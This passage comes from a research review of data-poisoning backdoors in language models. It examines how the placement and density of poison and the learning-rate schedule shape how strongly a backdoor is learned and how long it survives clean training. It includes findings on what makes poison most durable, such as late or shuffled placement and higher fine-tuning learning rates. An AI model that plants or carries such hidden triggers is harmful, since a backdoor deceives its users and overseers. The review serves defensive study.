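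The order of the training data has no effect in this solvable model. The examples are drawn independently, and the fitted weights depend only on sums over all of them, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the weights. The paper's "order of limits" refers to whether the poisoned share or the ratio of weights to examples goes to zero first, not to the order of the data.

Halder and colleagues add a separate, more speculative model of late pretraining in which time does matter. Training starts from a checkpoint that already has some damage from poison and continues on the same poisoned mixture. The old damage fades as a power of the summed learning rates since the checkpoint, while the influence of new poison grows. The model therefore separates the effects of poison before and after the checkpoint, but it does not compare different orderings of the same data.

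The fading has the same source as in the two-weight example. Along a direction where the clean loss has curvature λ, training multiplies the old displacement by e^(−λT), where T is the summed learning rate. With many directions of very low curvature, the combined damage can follow a power law. Removing the new poison from the equations would leave only this decaying part. This suggests how the theory might apply to continued clean pretraining, although the paper does not apply it there. An unused embedding row would be the extreme case, where λ = 0 and the displacement does not fade.

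Halder and colleagues found numerical evidence for many low-curvature directions in a 168-million-parameter model trained on up to 3 billion tokens, but they caution that experiments have not yet validated several of the theory's other assumptions. The theory gives a plausible reason for a backdoor to fade ever more slowly. But its agreement with the shape of the Pythia curve does not test the theory, because clean-text damage can follow a power law without ASR following one.

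### Backdoor removal as catastrophic forgetting

If the sign of an inner product determines whether training weakens a backdoor, a defender can try to make that product strongly negative. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for image models in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They treat learning the normal task, learning the backdoor and removing the backdoor as three successive tasks. They measure catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability while a model learns something new, by the squared change in the model's outputs on an earlier task's inputs.

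Using a linear approximation of the network, Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for removing a backdoor completely. The removal training should act directly against the weight change that created the backdoor, while its gradients stay orthogonal to the direction of the normal task. Ordinary clean training doesn't generally meet this condition. They cite earlier work that found the gradients of backdoor and clean tasks to be nearly orthogonal, which corresponds to the zero row in the first table. If the same is true of language models, it would explain why backdoors fade slowly, but under the first-order account, exactly orthogonal gradients would produce no fading at all.

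A defender usually lacks the poisoned data, so the method constructs altered images that set off the backdoor but still look like their true class, and trains the model to label them correctly. In tests against eight attacks on a small image classifier, using 5% of the clean training data, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.64% to 1.41%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. The drop in clean accuracy varied with how closely the backdoor was entangled with normal features. It was about 2 percentage points for a simple patch trigger and more than 10 for one of the attacks with low orthogonality.

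To test whether any trace of the backdoors remained, they briefly retrained the cleaned models on data that included a few poisoned samples, this time covering ten attacks. The attack success rate rose to 12.48% on average, compared with 45% to 78% after five other defences. An idealised defence that used the real triggered images did only slightly better, at 10.04%. These results support the view that training aligned against a backdoor removes more of it than training that suppresses its output. They don't measure how fast a backdoor fades under ordinary clean data, because every removal run included images built to resemble triggered ones.

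## Poison placed early, late or spread through training

The position of poison in a training run matters for two separate reasons. The model may learn the behaviour more easily at some points than at others, and the amount of clean training that follows also varies. If all the poison falls around step t of a run of T steps, the strength of the backdoor at the end is

S = L(t) · R(t, T),

where L(t) is its strength right after the poison and R(t, T) is its retention over the clean steps from t to T. A weak backdoor in the finished model could come from a small L or a small R, and a test of the finished model alone cannot tell which.

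### Learning the backdoor at three points in pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured L(t) separately. They took checkpoints of the 6.9B Pythia model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, which had trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens of clean text. They then trained each checkpoint on ten batches containing only poisoned samples for the English-to-German backdoor. They used the same learning rate for all three, the lowest in the original schedule, so that differences in step size would not hide the effect of the clean text.

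ASR was high after about four batches at every checkpoint. Training on four times as much clean text did not make the backdoor noticeably harder to learn. The number of batches needed was roughly the same when each checkpoint kept its original learning rate, although results at step 35,000 were noisier.

The test could have missed smaller differences. Each batch contains 1,024 poisoned samples, so if one checkpoint needed 3,200 samples and another needed 3,900, both would have reached high ASR during the fourth batch. The test also included no checkpoint from earlier than a quarter of the way through the run.

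Models seem to get better at memorising exact text as pretraining goes on. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests in which researchers took checkpoints of 160-million- and 2.8-billion-parameter models from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and trained them further on data containing repeated sequences. The later checkpoints memorised more after the same number of repetitions. The proposed reason is that a better language model needs less additional information to store a typical text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia result, because most of the improvement may come before step 35,000, or a switch to German may require so little storage that the improvement makes no difference.

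The checkpoint test does not show how strong a backdoor learned at step 35,000 would be at the end of the run, because Souly and colleagues did not train that model any further. Finishing the run would have taken another 108,000 steps on about 226 billion tokens of clean text.

### The same examples in three orders

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to test learning and retention together. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The training sets contained harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned samples, which paired harmful requests containing the trigger with compliant answers. Each set had as many refusals as poisoned samples. Each run made one pass through 1,000 or 10,000 examples, with a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005.

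In one order, all the examples were shuffled together. In the other two, the poisoned samples and refusals formed a mixed block at the start or the end. The table applies these orders to 100 poisoned samples in a set of 10,000.

| Position of poison | Harmless examples before the block | Clean examples after the last poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | about 9,800 | mostly ineffective |
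| End | 9,800 | almost none | similar to shuffling, given about 100 or more poisoned samples |
| Shuffled | no block | about 100 on average | most effective |

The pattern was similar with 1,000 examples, where a starting block with 100 poisoned samples left only 800 harmless examples, or 25 weight updates, to weaken the backdoor. Fading can therefore be much faster than in the late Pythia test, where the German backdoor was still present after 995 updates. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, learning rate, batch size and amount of poison, and any of these could explain the difference. Late poison was much less effective when the learning rate fell during the run, so its success here also depends on the constant rate.

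In longer runs with the poison at the start, ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of the number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues give this as 32,000 steps, but at their stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples take only about 3,100 steps, and 32,000 steps would need about a million examples. The example count is probably more reliable, because they use training sets of up to 100,000 examples elsewhere in the same experiments.

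The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so the backdoor faded without any training aimed directly at it. In this way the runs resemble continued clean pretraining. But the harmless examples had the same question-and-answer form as the triggered requests, so they may have disrupted this backdoor more than general web text would disrupt a language-switching backdoor.

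### What forgetting alone would predict

A simple model by Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, helps to separate the effects of order. Let w be the strength of a learned association, from 0 to 1. Each exposure closes a fraction a of the remaining gap to 1, and each step then removes a fraction d of the strength:

w(t+1) = (1 − d) · [w(t) + a · x(t) · (1 − w(t))],

where x(t) is 1 if step t contains an exposure and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, take a run of 100 steps with 10 exposures, a = 0.1 and d = 0.01. The final strength is 0.25 if the exposures fill the first ten steps, 0.46 if they come every tenth step, and 0.62 if they fill the last ten. Early exposures leave less behind because their effect decays over more steps.

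Gao and colleagues also tested this in a small neural network that learned to match 512 inputs to eight labels. Every run used the same 153,600 samples, including 55,512 extra ones for a chosen group of inputs, and only the timing of the extra samples differed. When weight decay removed 1.2% of each weight per step, the network's average probability for the correct label on the chosen inputs was 0.42 with early extra samples, 0.64 with evenly spread ones and 0.72 with late ones. Without weight decay, the gap between early and late was only 0.02.

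So the same number of exposures can produce quite different retention, but we can infer little about language models from the size of the effect in this network. At the settings in the earlier weight-decay example, each weight would shrink by only 0.001% per step. The chosen inputs also kept appearing among the ordinary samples, whereas clean training after poisoning contains no poison.

Language models have shown the same tendency in fine-tuning. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted canaries, which are artificial secrets that let researchers test what a model has memorised. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, to classify bank customers' questions, and added records containing four-digit codes. Each code appeared eight times, all in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They then ranked the correct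 code among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the model gave it, and calculated

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank).

At a constant learning rate, the median exposure was 3.68 for early codes (a rank of about 780), 8.74 for middle ones (about 23) and 13.29 for late ones (about 1). The order reversed when the learning rate decayed, so later placement does not always increase memorisation.

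Forgetting explains only part of the Llama results. It explains why poison at the start did worse than poison at the end when there were many poisoned samples, but not why shuffled poison did best, since the simple model predicts that late exposures work better than evenly spread ones. The model's prediction is also wrong when there are very few poisoned samples.

### Path dependence with 20 samples

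Souly and colleagues could plant the Llama backdoor with 20 poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The harmless data was the same in both cases, and only its position relative to the poison changed.

In the model by Gao and colleagues, poison at the start could not do better than poison at the end, whatever the number of samples. If the strength is zero, decay before an exposure has nothing to remove, so the exposure leaves a strength of a. If the decay comes after the exposure, only (1 − d) · a is left.

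Souly and colleagues conclude that the harmless fine-tuning prevented 20 later samples from planting the backdoor, but did not completely remove a backdoor that 20 earlier samples had planted. They call this path dependence, meaning that the finished model depends on the order of the training data as well as its content. In support, they found that when the poison came at the end, fewer poisoned samples were needed in the 1,000-example sets than in the 10,000-example sets, where more harmless training came first.

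They say they have no good explanation, but they tentatively suggest that the harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a place from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn. They did not examine the weights to test this.

The 20-sample result seems to conflict with one of the paper's figure captions, which describes poison at the start as "mostly ineffective". Both can be true if poison at the start left a weak backdoor, stronger than the one 20 samples produced at the end but much weaker than the one shuffled poison produced. A weak backdoor would also fit the near-zero ASR after 100,000 clean examples. On this reading, the result shows only that a little of early poison's effect can survive an amount of clean training that would have blocked the same poison if the clean training had come first, not that early poison is especially durable.

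The Pythia checkpoint test showed no such resistance, as later checkpoints learned the backdoor about as quickly as earlier ones. But it used thousands of poisoned samples, and even in the Llama runs the resistance mattered little once there were about 100 poisoned samples. It is therefore still unclear whether clean pretraining makes a model harder to poison with very few documents. The type of clean data may also matter, because Pythia's clean text came from the same mixture throughout, while Llama's harmless fine-tuning set was new and much narrower.

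### Planted text in one part of a pretraining run

The closest pretraining experiment to the Llama order tests concerns memorised text, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors, by analogy. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models from scratch on ordinary web text with planted book passages, biographies, test questions and other material. Some planted texts appeared once and others up to 256 times, and together they made up 0.08% of the tokens in a 100-billion-token run.

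Wei and colleagues planted texts during only part of training in six of these runs, which they call Timing runs. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens over 48,000 steps. Two models received the planted texts in the first or second half of training, and four in a single quarter. The published plots label these models InsertRange(0,25), InsertRange(25,50) and so on, after the percentages of training at which the insertions began and ended.

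Wei and colleagues tested each single-quarter model every 2,000 steps on texts that appeared 256 times. They measured the probability the model gave to planted Wikipedia passages, and how often it gave a planted sentence a higher probability than a paraphrase. Both scores rose while the model was training on the planted texts, peaked once all of them had appeared, and then declined.

The model given the planted texts in the first quarter of training then trained on another 75 billion tokens without them, and by the end it showed no memorisation. The model given them in the last quarter memorised more than one given them throughout the run. This happened even though the learning rate fell over most of the run, which made the late texts move the weights less per step. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early to reduce the risk that a model will reproduce it.

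*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) also found that data seen later in training affects the model more. The paper describes ten experiments run together while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. In one, the probability the model gave to a batch's text jumped right after it trained on that batch, then lost much of that gain. In another, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of some training text, and the noise's influence on the model was easier to detect when the text came later. They also planted backdoors, including one that made the model repeat its prompt after the trigger, which worked at the end of training. But as in *Gaperon*, poison kept arriving throughout the run, so this result doesn't show whether a backdoor lasts when the poison comes only early.

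### Why memorised passages may fade differently

Some evidence suggests that memorised passages fade faster than backdoors. Given the same number of copies of a passage, the Hubble models memorised it less when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. But in the 72-model experiment, extra clean text had little effect on the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor. If memorised passages and backdoors faded at the same rate, extra clean text should have affected them more similarly.

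However, the gaps between copies were longer in Hubble than in the runs that tested dilution of the gibberish backdoor at a fixed model size, where they averaged no more than about 0.3 billion tokens. In Hubble, even a passage with 256 copies appeared only about once every 0.4 billion tokens in the shorter run and once every 2 billion in the longer one. With 16 copies, the gaps were about 6 and 31 billion tokens. Dilution might therefore weaken backdoors too if the gaps were long enough.

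Reproducing a passage and learning a language-switch backdoor also require the model to store different things. To reproduce a passage, the model has to predict a particular sequence of words, and one error can spoil everything after it. For the backdoor, it has to switch to German after the trigger, and can then continue using its existing knowledge of the language. The poisoned samples also place the trigger in many different texts, so training repeatedly reinforces a general rule instead of one fixed passage.

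Wei and colleagues found that varied wording can change what a model retains. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies and another on exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the paraphrase-trained model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone. However, training on paraphrased test questions did not help models answer the original questions. The study did not compare how quickly the two kinds of memory fade, so its results are a reason for caution about the analogy, but they do not show that backdoors last longer.

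The measurements differ too. The probability of a passage can fall gradually from the first clean step, while ASR can stay at its ceiling as a backdoor starts to weaken. For these reasons, the Hubble results support the expectation that early poison will leave less behind than late poison, but they don't show how many clean tokens it should take to remove a backdoor.

### Density within a batch and gaps between exposures

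The same amount of poison, at about the same stage of training, can be spread over few or many weight updates. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming Pythia from its halfway checkpoint and varying both the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

For a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned samples to reach a particular attack success rate at all three frequencies. At higher densities, it needed more poisoned samples but slightly fewer steps, so neither number fully determined success.

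This density effect would not appear if the gradients stayed constant and the optimiser used them directly. Suppose a share p of a batch is poisoned. The batch gradient is then

g = p · g_b + (1 − p) · g_c,

where g_b and g_c are again the gradients on poisoned and clean text. Over n steps, the poison contributes a movement of −η · n · p · g_b. Because n · p is proportional to the total number of poisoned samples, two steps at 50% should have the same effect as ten steps at 10%.

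There are two plausible reasons why this doesn't hold in practice. Real optimisers rescale the gradient, so five times as much poison in a batch doesn't move the weights five times as far. Training also recalculates the gradient after each update, so several small moves can follow a curved path that one large move would miss. Souly and colleagues offer a related hypothesis for further study, that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. These steps evidently don't have to be consecutive, since putting four clean batches between poisoned ones did not increase the number of samples needed.

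The hypothesis could also help explain why shuffling worked best in the Llama runs, although Souly and colleagues don't make this connection. When 100 poisoned samples and 100 refusals are in one block, a batch size of 32 gives only six or seven updates that contain poison. When the data is shuffled, the poisoned samples are scattered among 10,000 examples and fall into about 86 of the run's 313 batches. But this does not explain the path dependence with 20 samples, because the block spans the same number of updates at the start of training as at the end.

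Souly and colleagues expect the density effect to matter little for realistic attacks, because a batch would rarely contain many poisoned samples. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered across billions of tokens, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so the number of poisoned documents almost equals the number of poisoned updates.

Much longer gaps between appearances may have their own effect on memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this while training Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. The model saw each secret code only twice, 16, 63 or 125 updates apart, in a run of about 313 updates. Among codes that last appeared at about the same stage of training, those with a gap of 125 updates had a higher median exposure than those with a gap of 16. This was true whether the last appearance came near the middle of the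 run, at nearly three-quarters or close to the end.

If forgetting happened at a constant rate, the shorter gap would lead to better memorisation, because the effect of the first appearance would have less time to decay. The longer gap might help memorisation in some other way, but the learning rate is a simpler possible explanation. The learning rate fell during these runs, and a longer gap put the first appearance earlier, when each update was larger.

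## How the learning rate shapes both learning and forgetting

The learning rate affects a backdoor in two opposite ways. If the rate is high when the model trains on a poisoned document, that document moves the weights further towards the unwanted behaviour. A high rate afterwards makes the updates from clean text larger, so they erase more of that change. Because one schedule sets both rates, moving a document to another point in the run changes both how much the model learns from it and how much it later forgets.

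The second effect depends on all the later steps together. For an exposure at step t in a run of T steps, the cumulative learning rate is

Λ(t) = η(t+1) + η(t+2) + … + η(T).

A thousand later steps at a rate of 0.0001 and ten thousand at 0.00001 both add 0.1 to this sum.

### What common schedules do to early and late documents

A linear schedule lowers the learning rate by the same amount at every step. A cosine schedule lowers it slowly at first, fastest at the midpoint, and slowly again near the end. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it over a short final stretch.

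The table compares documents that appear 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through a run. The calculations leave out the brief warm-up and assume that the falling schedules end at zero and that the warmup-stable-decay schedule falls over the last 20% of steps. Rates are percentages of the peak rate, and cumulative rates are percentages of the total for a run held at the peak throughout.

| Schedule | Rate at the early, middle and late document | Cumulative rate after each |
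|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100, 100, 100 | 90, 50, 10 |
| Linear | 90, 50, 10 | 40.5, 12.5, 0.5 |
| Cosine | 98, 50, 2 | 40, 9, 0.1 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 100, 100, 50 | 80, 40, 2.5 |

Under the linear and cosine schedules, a document seen late in training hardly changes the weights, but almost no learning follows that could erase its effect. The warmup-stable-decay schedule gives a document at the midpoint twice the learning rate that a linear schedule does, and more than three times the cumulative learning rate afterwards. Whether the document's final effect is larger or smaller than under the linear schedule depends on how quickly the model forgets, which we can't determine from the schedule alone.

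### The rate when the poison appears

Most of the direct evidence on backdoors comes from fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier, and Souly and colleagues used it to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Reaching an ASR of 80% took about 20 poisoned samples at a multiplier of 16 and about 90 at a multiplier of 1. Raising the learning rate 16-fold therefore cut the number of poisoned samples needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

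Late poison in their Llama runs may have been so much less effective when the learning rate declined linearly than when it was constant because the rate was very low by the time the poison arrived. In a set of 10,000 examples, a final block of 100 poisoned samples and 100 refusals fills the last 2% of the updates. If the rate falls to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over that block, so the block's six or seven updates together move the weights less than a tenth as far as one update at the start would.

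The Pythia checkpoints are a partial exception. When each checkpoint kept its original learning rate, the earliest one had the highest rate but did not learn the backdoor noticeably faster, perhaps because the test was too coarse to show a difference. Its ASR was noisier, as we would expect from larger updates, which can overshoot and change the model's behaviour considerably between batches.

### The same training run with and without a document

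None of these backdoor experiments tracked both learning and forgetting as the learning rate changed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) did so for ordinary documents, so its results apply to backdoors only by analogy. The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, this model goes through a "mid-training" stage of 50 billion tokens, in which the learning rate falls linearly from about 0.000074 to zero. The stage has 23,852 updates of 2.1 million tokens each, as many tokens per update as in Pythia's training.

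The institute had published the model from the start of this stage, the data order, and the finished run, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat the stage with the same data in the same order, replacing only 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. The institute's run, which did not include those documents, served as the control.

The researchers chose the documents from 7,814 pairs, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The two documents in each pair matched in source, length and how well the model could already predict them. A coin flip decided which one went into training. For each document, the researchers computed the average log-probability per token in the new run and subtracted the twin run's value. They then subtracted the left-out document's result from its partner's.

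The second subtraction was essential. ArXiv papers that neither run had trained on were 0.0421 nats per token more probable in the new run, probably because it had trained on many other arXiv papers. Including a paper once had a smaller effect, 0.0232 nats per token. A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural, so this gain means that the model gives each token a probability 2.3% higher on (geometric) average.

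The main results come from 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents that appeared once. At the end of the stage, the average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, and the included document had gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

### Why the finished model seems to forget nothing

A document's position in training hardly changed its effect on the finished model. Over the first 90% of the run, the final effect rose slightly with later placement, by 0.00036 nats per token for every 1,000 updates. Taken alone, this would suggest that the model doesn't forget a document over tens of billions of tokens.

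The intermediate checkpoints show that this conclusion is wrong. Banaei and colleagues had 24 checkpoints of each run, about 1,000 updates apart. A document's effect was zero before its insertion, jumped at the next checkpoint and then declined.

| | Inserted before update 4,000 | Inserted after update 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect, in nats per token | 0.0843 | 0.0217 |
| Share of the peak left at the end | 21% | 82% |
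| Effect left at the end (the product) | 0.0177 | 0.0178 |

The model learned about four times as much from an early document as from a late one but then forgot most of it, so the two ended up almost equal. Banaei and colleagues stress that this depends on the schedule, so a different schedule could clearly favor early or late documents. Documents between the early and late windows must have ended slightly higher, at around 0.024, since the average over all placements was 0.0221.

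Between the two windows, the average learning rate fell about elevenfold, but the peak fell only about fourfold. Part of this gap probably comes from the timing of the measurements. The first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after an insertion, and by then a high rate had already erased some of an early document's effect. The true early peak must therefore have been higher than 0.0843, and every retention figure from this study is an upper limit.

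### Forgetting that slows down

Banaei and colleagues pooled all the documents by the number of updates since insertion and found retention of 68% after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Retention fell much more slowly than it would in an exponential decline, where every update removes the same fraction of what is left. The last column shows values from an exponential curve that passes through the first figure, using the midpoint of each range.

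| Updates since insertion | Measured retention | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 28% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 3% |

This resembles the slowing decline of the German backdoor in the late Pythia test. But here the learning rate was also falling, so updates long after an insertion were smaller than those soon after it. The groups also contained different documents, since only those from the first half of the run had 12,000 updates left. Forgetting could appear to slow when plotted against the number of updates even if a constant fraction were lost per unit of learning rate. Measuring forgetting against cumulative learning rate would test this.

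### Counting learning rate instead of steps

In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether cumulative learning rate is the variable that governs forgetting. Their 4-billion-parameter model answers a search query with a two-token code for one of 201 million web pages. It learned these answers from about a billion query-page pairs. Each pair links a short input to a particular output, so it is a somewhat closer analogy to a backdoor than a memorised passage is, although the model was fine-tuned for this one task.

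In one round of training, the right page was still among the model's first ten answers while the cumulative learning rate (the sum of the rates at each step) since the model last saw the pair stayed below about 0.29. The model had half forgotten the pair at about 0.42 and had forgotten it above about 0.56. At the peak rate of 0.0001, these sums equal 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps of training.

The number of steps alone was a poor predictor of forgetting. In a later round, the model trained for about 5,900 steps after seeing some of the pairs, but the learning rate was falling, so its sum over those steps was only about 0.30. The model still ranked the right page first for 88.2% of these pairs, as often as for pairs it had seen more recently. At the peak learning rate, the sum over 5,900 steps would have been 0.59, past the point at which the model forgot pairs in the earlier round.

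Xu and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depends on the amount of data. They retrained a 600-million-parameter model on the same samples with batches between half and four times the usual size, scaling the learning rate in proportion. They then compared pairs followed by a cumulative learning rate of about 0.21 with pairs followed by about 0.035. At every batch size, the model retained between 67% and 72% as much of the first group as of the second. They attribute this to the optimiser, Adam, which changes the weights at each step roughly in proportion to the learning rate, however many samples the batch contains. For a backdoor, this would mean that a billion clean tokens in large batches erase less than a billion in small batches at the same learning rate.

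Forgetting could also happen because the model's capacity is full and new pairs push out old ones. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared training sets of 8 million and 32 million pages. Models seemed to retain pairs from the larger set less well, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared only pairs followed by the same amount of training. They also trained without weight decay, so the forgetting must have come from later updates interfering with earlier ones.

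One comparison separates the learning rate's effect on learning from its effect on forgetting. Two versions of the last round used the same samples in the same order but different learning rate schedules. For one group of pairs, the cumulative learning rate after the exposure was almost the same in both versions (0.45 and 0.44), but the rate at the exposure was 79% of the peak in the first version and 35% in the second. Accuracy on these pairs rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first version and by 0.3 in the second. The model learned almost nothing from exposures at a fifth of the peak rate or less.

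Here learning decreased faster than the learning rate, whereas in OLMo it decreased more slowly. The difference may come from how learning was measured. Banaei and colleagues recorded small changes in probability, but a page counts as correct only if it ranks above every other page. ASR is more like the page measure, because a small increase in the probability of German doesn't affect it until German becomes the more likely continuation.

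Xu and colleagues' thresholds and curves describe their own models, and the thresholds depend on the measure. In other runs, which counted only first-place answers, a cumulative learning rate of just 0.04 to 0.12 was enough for the larger models to lose half of what a pair had added. They ran each configuration once, on private data. So a figure such as 0.42 isn't a general estimate of how much clean training a backdoor survives.

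A raw sum of learning rates may also be the wrong quantity to compare across models. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divided the learning rate by the overall size of the weights in the matrix it updates, because the same update matters less when the weights are large. They trained pairs of models with different learning rates and weight sizes but the same ratio of learning rate to weight size at every step. In 26 comparisons, the loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average, while changing only the random seed in a typical set-up produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

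Liu and colleagues studied the loss during pretraining and did not measure forgetting. If their result also holds for forgetting, a better version of Λ would be the sum of these ratios, and the same schedule would erase less in a model whose weights had grown. Weight decay would then speed up forgetting indirectly, by keeping the weights small and each update large relative to them.

With these reservations, cumulative learning rate can help show whether the falling learning rate explains why forgetting slowed in OLMo. Under the published schedule, the learning rates after insertion add up to about 0.74 on average for documents inserted before update 4,000, and about 0.008 for those inserted after update 20,000. The late documents lost 18% of their peak effect over that 0.008. If every further 0.008 had removed another 18% of what remained, the early documents would have kept less than a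 millionth of their peak effect, but they kept 21%. The falling rate therefore can't account for the whole slowdown. Some of a document's effect seems to disappear almost at once, while the rest is much harder to erase.

### A toy model of placement

The two effects can be combined in a simple formula. It is a toy model for comparing schedules, and its numbers are invented. Let the final strength of a learned behaviour be

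S = Σ η(tᵢ) · f(Λ(tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the exposures, tᵢ is the step of exposure i, and f is the fraction that survives the cumulative learning rate that follows. To let forgetting slow down, take

f(Λ) = 1 / (1 + Λ/10).

Suppose the run has 100 steps and a peak rate of 1. With a linear schedule, a document at step 50 is trained on at a rate of 0.5, and the cumulative rate after it is 12.5. Its final strength is 0.5 / (1 + 1.25), or 0.22. The table gives the final strength for a single document at step 10, 50 or 90.

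| Schedule | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Cosine | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At a constant learning rate, a document's placement affects only how much of it the model forgets, so the late document has the largest remaining effect. When the rate declines linearly, the middle document has the largest remaining effect and the late one the smallest. The warmup-stable-decay schedule gives much the same result as a constant rate here, because the late document still appears at half the peak rate.

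Several results fit this pattern. The Llama backdoor from late poison depended on a constant learning rate. The secret codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues planted switched order when the rate decayed. In OLMo, where the rate fell linearly, documents from the middle of the run had a slightly larger final effect than those from the start or end.

The Hubble models fit less well, because late texts left a much stronger memory than early ones even though the learning rate also fell over most of the run. A different curve for f can reproduce that order. With exponential forgetting, f(Λ) = e^(−Λ/10), the linear schedule leaves 0.02 for the early document, 0.14 for the middle one and 0.10 for the late one. The formula therefore can't predict whether early or late poison leaves the stronger effect under a falling learning rate until someone has measured f for the behaviour being studied.

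Some evidence supports adding up the effects of individual exposures. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the final effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. Spacing made little difference, as four copies within 1% of the run had an effect of 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies without that restriction.

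The other assumptions are weaker. Learning was not proportional to the learning rate in any of the experiments that varied it. The formula also leaves out any effect of clean training before the poison, so it can't reproduce the Llama result with 20 poisoned samples, where earlier harmless training blocked the backdoor. S measures strength, which ASR doesn't track closely. None of the groups discussed here has tested the formula on a backdoor planted in pretraining. A test would require training on the same poison at different learning rates, then on clean data under different schedules.

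If the formula is roughly right, developers who use only vetted data in a final stage with a low learning rate would keep new poison out but do little to remove the backdoors the model had already learned. With the linear schedule, the backdoor from a document at step 50 loses only about 2% of its strength over the last ten steps, compared with 17% at a constant rate.

### Restarting at a higher rate

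Developers often take a finished model and train it further, which usually means raising the learning rate again. The toy model predicts that clean training after such a restart would erase much more of a backdoor than the same number of steps at the old, low rate. If the linear run continues for 20 clean steps, the backdoor from the document at step 50 loses 8% of its remaining strength at a tenth of the peak rate and 47% at the full peak rate.

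How much the model forgets would also depend on when it learned the behaviour. At the peak rate, the 20 extra steps remove 28% of what is left from the document at step 10 and 66% of what is left from the one at step 90. The early document's effect has already been through more training, so what remains of it is the part that is hard to erase. With exponential forgetting, both would lose the same fraction, so a restart could help to distinguish the two curves.

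Xu and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they raised the learning rate back to its peak at the start of each round. The share of search traffic for which their model put the right page at the top fell by 4.6 percentage points in one round and 3.6 in the next before recovering. The training data still contained the pairs, which would explain the recovery. Clean training data has no poisoned examples to restore a backdoor in the same way. But the drop also illustrates a drawback of using a restart as a defence, since a higher rate erases wanted knowledge along with the backdoor.

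The late Pythia test used the lowest learning rate in the schedule. On this account, the backdoor faded slowly because each clean step moved the weights so little, and it should fade in fewer steps if training restarts at a higher rate. Souly and colleagues did not run that comparison.

Post-training also restarts the learning rate, and Banaei and colleagues followed their documents through it. They put both OLMo runs through the institute's full post-training recipe, with the same data and seeds. Fine-tuning began at about 40% of the starting learning rate of mid-training. The cumulative learning rate of the whole recipe is about 0.21, and fine-tuning accounts for roughly 95% of it.

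| Stage | Effect, in nats per token | Share of the mid-training effect | Effect divided by its spread across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.71 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.65 |
| After preference training | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.58 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.55 |

The average effect fell during fine-tuning, as expected from the cumulative learning rate, but then regained most of that loss in preference training. Forgetting can't produce this recovery. The average rose because preference training made the differences between documents larger in general. Relative to the spread of those differences, the effect declined at every stage and ended at 77% of its original size.

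The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so a document with an unusually large effect after mid-training often no longer had one after post-training. The 89% retention is an average over thousands of documents, so it could be a poor guide to whether one particular behaviour, such as a backdoor, survives. Still, the result makes it unlikely that post-training removes the traces of pretraining data simply by adding more updates.

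## How many clean examples weaken the behaviour when they address it directly

Training on ordinary text weakens a backdoor only slowly, as a side effect. A developer who suspects a particular behaviour can instead write examples that oppose it, and far fewer of these may be enough. What these examples can contain depends on what the developer knows about the backdoor. The table shows the options for the English-to-German backdoor, again with the invented trigger "copper lantern nine".

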